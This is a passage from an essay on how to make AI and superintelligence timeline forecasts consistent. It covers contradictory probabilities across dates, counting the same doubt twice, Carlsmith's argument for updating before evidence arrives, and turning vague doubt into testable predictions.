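| 3 | 60% | 70% | 5% | 44% |
| 10 | 30% | 95% | 15% | 39% |

The results can't all be right, even though each row looks sensible. If superintelligence has arrived by year three, it has also arrived by year ten, so the ten-year probability can't be lower than the three-year probability. More generally, if one event implies another, the first can't be more probable. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this rule to test AI forecasters in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

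Someone could make money from her mistake. She would buy a ticket for 44 cents that pays $1 if superintelligence arrives by year three, and sell one for 39 cents that pays $1 if it arrives by year ten. After both trades, she loses 5 cents if it arrives by year three or doesn't arrive within ten years, and $1.05 if it arrives between those dates.

The error comes from treating trust as a separate number for each date. Together, her figures describe how long she expects the model to keep working. They imply a 30% chance that it works for all ten years, 30% that it fails between years three and ten, 30% that it fails between years one and three, and 10% that it fails in the first year.

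In futures where the model fails after year three, it was still right up to then, so superintelligence has already arrived in 70% of them. But the forecaster's ten-year calculation gives all of these futures the 15% fallback, as if superintelligence would disappear once the trend broke.

The forecaster can repair her forecast by following each group of futures separately. She uses the model's output until the model fails, then keeps the probability built up so far and adds to it at the fallback's slower rate. For example, the fallback rises from 5% to 15% between years three and ten, so about a tenth of the futures still without superintelligence at year three get it by year ten. If 30% of a group is still without it at year three, she adds about three percentage points. The table makes the sceptical assumption that the model fails at the very start of each period.

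| When the model fails | Chance | Arrival by year 1 | By year 3 | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not within ten years | 30% | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Between years 3 and 10 | 30% | 20% | 70% | 73% |
| Between years 1 and 3 | 30% | 20% | 22% | 31% |
| In the first year | 10% | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| All futures | 100% | 18% | 49% | 61% |

Her ten-year probability is now 61% instead of 39%. Her distrust still keeps it far below the 95% that the model alone gave, but that distrust now only slows the rise in probability after year three and can't make the probability fall.

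She might object that 61% is far more than she believes, in which case she may have misunderstood her own doubt. If she suspects that time horizons never measured research ability, that problem affects the three-year forecast as much as the ten-year one, and she should trust the forecasts less at every date. The contradiction shows that at least one of her numbers is wrong, but she has to go back to her reasons to find out which.

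Some experimental evidence supports going back to the reasons behind a forecast. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to repair an AI forecaster that often contradicted itself. Moving its numbers just far enough to remove the contradictions improved its accuracy score by 2.8%. They then trained a second AI to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts before adjusting them, which improved the score by 9.3%. The same method without the reasoning improved it by only 2.7%. The questions resolved within months, so the result may not carry over to forecasts ten years ahead.

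Fixing the contradiction by adjusting only the numbers would work badly here. The smallest adjustment that removes it sets both the three-year and the ten-year probabilities to 41.5%. That leaves no chance of superintelligence arriving in the seven years between, which nobody believes.

### Doubting a date without doubting the outcome

A forecaster can doubt a particular date or route to superintelligence without lowering her total probability that it arrives. Suppose she gives it a 25% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 70% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2036. She then decides that nobody can predict the timing of the feedback in AI research so precisely. She can cut 2027 to 10% and spread the other 15 percentage points over the next nine years, which keeps the total for the whole period at 70%.

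The same distinction applies to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 only the most likely year, so a reader could think that year very unlikely and still agree with them about the next decade.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo handled his own doubts by keeping his model's median and widening the range on both sides, so his forecast stayed coherent. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no artificial general intelligence in 2050.

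To lower the probability that superintelligence arrives within the decade, a forecaster needs a reason for doubt that applies to the whole decade, such as a lasting limit on what current methods can do. A two-year chip shortage mostly moves arrival from one year to a later one.

### Counting the same doubt twice

A forecaster who finds a conclusion implausible can easily count that impression more than once, because it can enter the calculation in several places. Suppose she would normally trust a model like hers at 80%. The model's output is 60% and her estimate without the model is 5%, so she gets 49%. That seems implausible, so she lowers her trust to 50% and gets 32.5%. That still seems implausible, so she halves the result to about 16%. Each adjustment seems modest, but together they cut her estimate by about two thirds.

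The first cut may be legitimate, because a model that gives a startling result is more likely to be broken. Suppose one in 20 sound models would give a result this extreme, compared with one in five broken ones. Her trust should then be

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 50%

Her fallback of 5% can also reflect the rarity of great upheavals. This isn't double counting, because she uses the rarity in two separate steps of one calculation, to judge whether the model is broken and to decide what to expect if it is. But the 32.5% then already takes the rarity fully into account, so she has no grounds for halving it.

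Williams rightly includes his "default scepticism" in the priors, and a reader who has done the same shouldn't apply it again to the conclusion.

A forecaster can catch herself counting the same reason twice by writing beside each discount the fact that justifies it. "The code is untested" and "few people have looked for counterarguments" are separate reasons, so she can use both. "Nothing like this has ever happened" and "it just sounds absurd" may well be the same reason in different words.

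### Moving before the evidence arrives

People often find AI forecasts more believable as the events get closer. Carlsmith noticed this in himself. He first heard about AI risk at a picnic in 2013 and laughed. He later accepted much of the argument, but it never felt real, and he took that as a sign that the argument might be wrong. When a new generation of chatbots arrived, he had explicitly allowed for something like them, but he still felt surprised. He concluded that his gut feeling hadn't reflected information he already had.

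Carlsmith argues that someone who expects to find a conclusion more credible later should move towards it now. His example uses GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote in 2023. Suppose a person thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will give AI catastrophe a 50% chance once she has seen it, and if it isn't, she will say 10%. Her probability today should therefore be

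0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Before GPT-6 exists, the danger feels abstract to a forecaster, so she imagines that even a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise her estimate of the danger only to 20%. That puts her estimate today at 18%. When GPT-6 arrives just as she expected, her estimate jumps to 50%, although she has learned little that she didn't already think likely.

Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that somebody would build sufficiently advanced AI by then. Together these figures implied that if he saw such a machine, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

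The argument also applies to superintelligence forecasts. Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence by 2030 a 10% chance. She thinks it 60% likely that by the end of 2027 an AI will carry out a year-long research project on its own. She would raise her forecast to 40% if that happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Given those three numbers, her current forecast should be 26%. If she wants to keep 10%, she has to explain which of the three is wrong.

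Something like this may have happened in November 2026, when many people shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought many of them were "fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was going, and he asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. That is a little unfair, since an outside check on a company's account of itself is real evidence. But anyone who had thought the report would probably confirm the speed-up should have made most of the change beforehand. (Mowshowitz himself puts AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.)

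Even careful forecasters delay updates they expect to make. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that private information pushed him towards earlier dates "in expectation", and that he planned to update in a month or three. By Carlsmith's argument, he should have updated immediately. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, though they attributed the change mostly to newly published measurements.

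### When the argument doesn't apply

Carlsmith notes that people can coherently predict the direction in which they will probably change their minds, as long as the average expected change is zero. In an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. She expects to pass a sign after a mile if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and her estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her estimate will drop to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 8%.

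Someone can therefore expect to become more worried about superintelligence and still be right not to raise their estimate of the risk now. But if a rise is very likely, it has to be small. If the person in the boat sees no sign and raises her estimate to 50%, either she has learned something else or her first estimate was wrong.

The argument also assumes that the forecaster's later self will judge better. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate at home for that reason. Sempere observes that people often become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he suspects social pressure. A forecaster who expects to change her mind because everyone around her will have changed theirs has much less reason to update in advance than one who expects to see better data.

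Seeing AI progress up close can also dull a person's reaction to it. Carlsmith mentions the habit of deciding that whatever a computer has just done wasn't real intelligence. He still generally trusts his later self, because that self will have seen more. He thinks this should hold whether he becomes more frightened or less.

Finally, forecasters should not defend an old estimate just to be consistent. Someone who said one in five million and now thinks 20% has broken the rules of consistent forecasting, because her first estimate implied that she should be almost certain never to reach 20%. But the first estimate may have been careless, and Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number.

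### Turning a doubt into a forecast

A forecaster who finds a conclusion implausible can get further by naming the step she doubts, because the calculations need inputs that a general sense of implausibility doesn't supply. In August, Lifland and colleagues did this for their own method. They named the choice of threshold and the trend's acceleration as its weak steps, and could then look for methods that depended less on them.

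She should also state a cause and say what she would expect to see if it were real. In December 2025, for example, Kokotajlo considered why time horizons had grown faster since 2024. One explanation was that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts. If that was the cause, growth should fall back towards its older rate from about the time he wrote, because companies couldn't keep scaling at that pace once reinforcement learning took up most of their training compute.

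That doubt can be tested, and so far it looks wrong. By April Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and METR's November update still found doublings every three to four months. The explanation could still be right, because he had added that the slowdown might take longer to begin. A doubter who wants a clear test should give a date by which the slowdown will have begun.

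*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, suggests two events that should make planners reconsider longer timelines: AI completing, on its own, software projects that last several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. For each event, a sceptic can write down today how likely she thinks it is, and how likely she would consider superintelligence if it did or didn't happen. Her present estimate for superintelligence should equal the average of those two later estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome. If it doesn't, she can correct her estimates now and avoid Carlsmith's mistake.

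The wording of the question also needs care. The RAND report cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that take over all human jobs. These milestones sound almost alike, so two forecasters could disagree by decades just because they had different ones in mind.

It also helps to forecast direction, speed and scale separately, following Williams's division, because a single grade for a whole scenario can hide that some parts held up better than others. For example, the measured quantities fell behind *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

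Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that AI will eventually do most AI research. If it does, she gives a 35% chance that this will happen by the end of 2028. If it happens by then, she gives a 40% chance that AI will far exceed the best people at nearly every task within another year. Multiplying these gives a 13% chance of all three. If she finds the last step hard to believe and halves its probability to 20%, the total falls to about 7%, but she still has a 33% chance of automated research by the end of 2028. If Anthropic's models then improve faster and faster in 2027, she should raise the 35%. To decide whether 20% was too low, she would need separate evidence about what automated researchers can achieve in a year.
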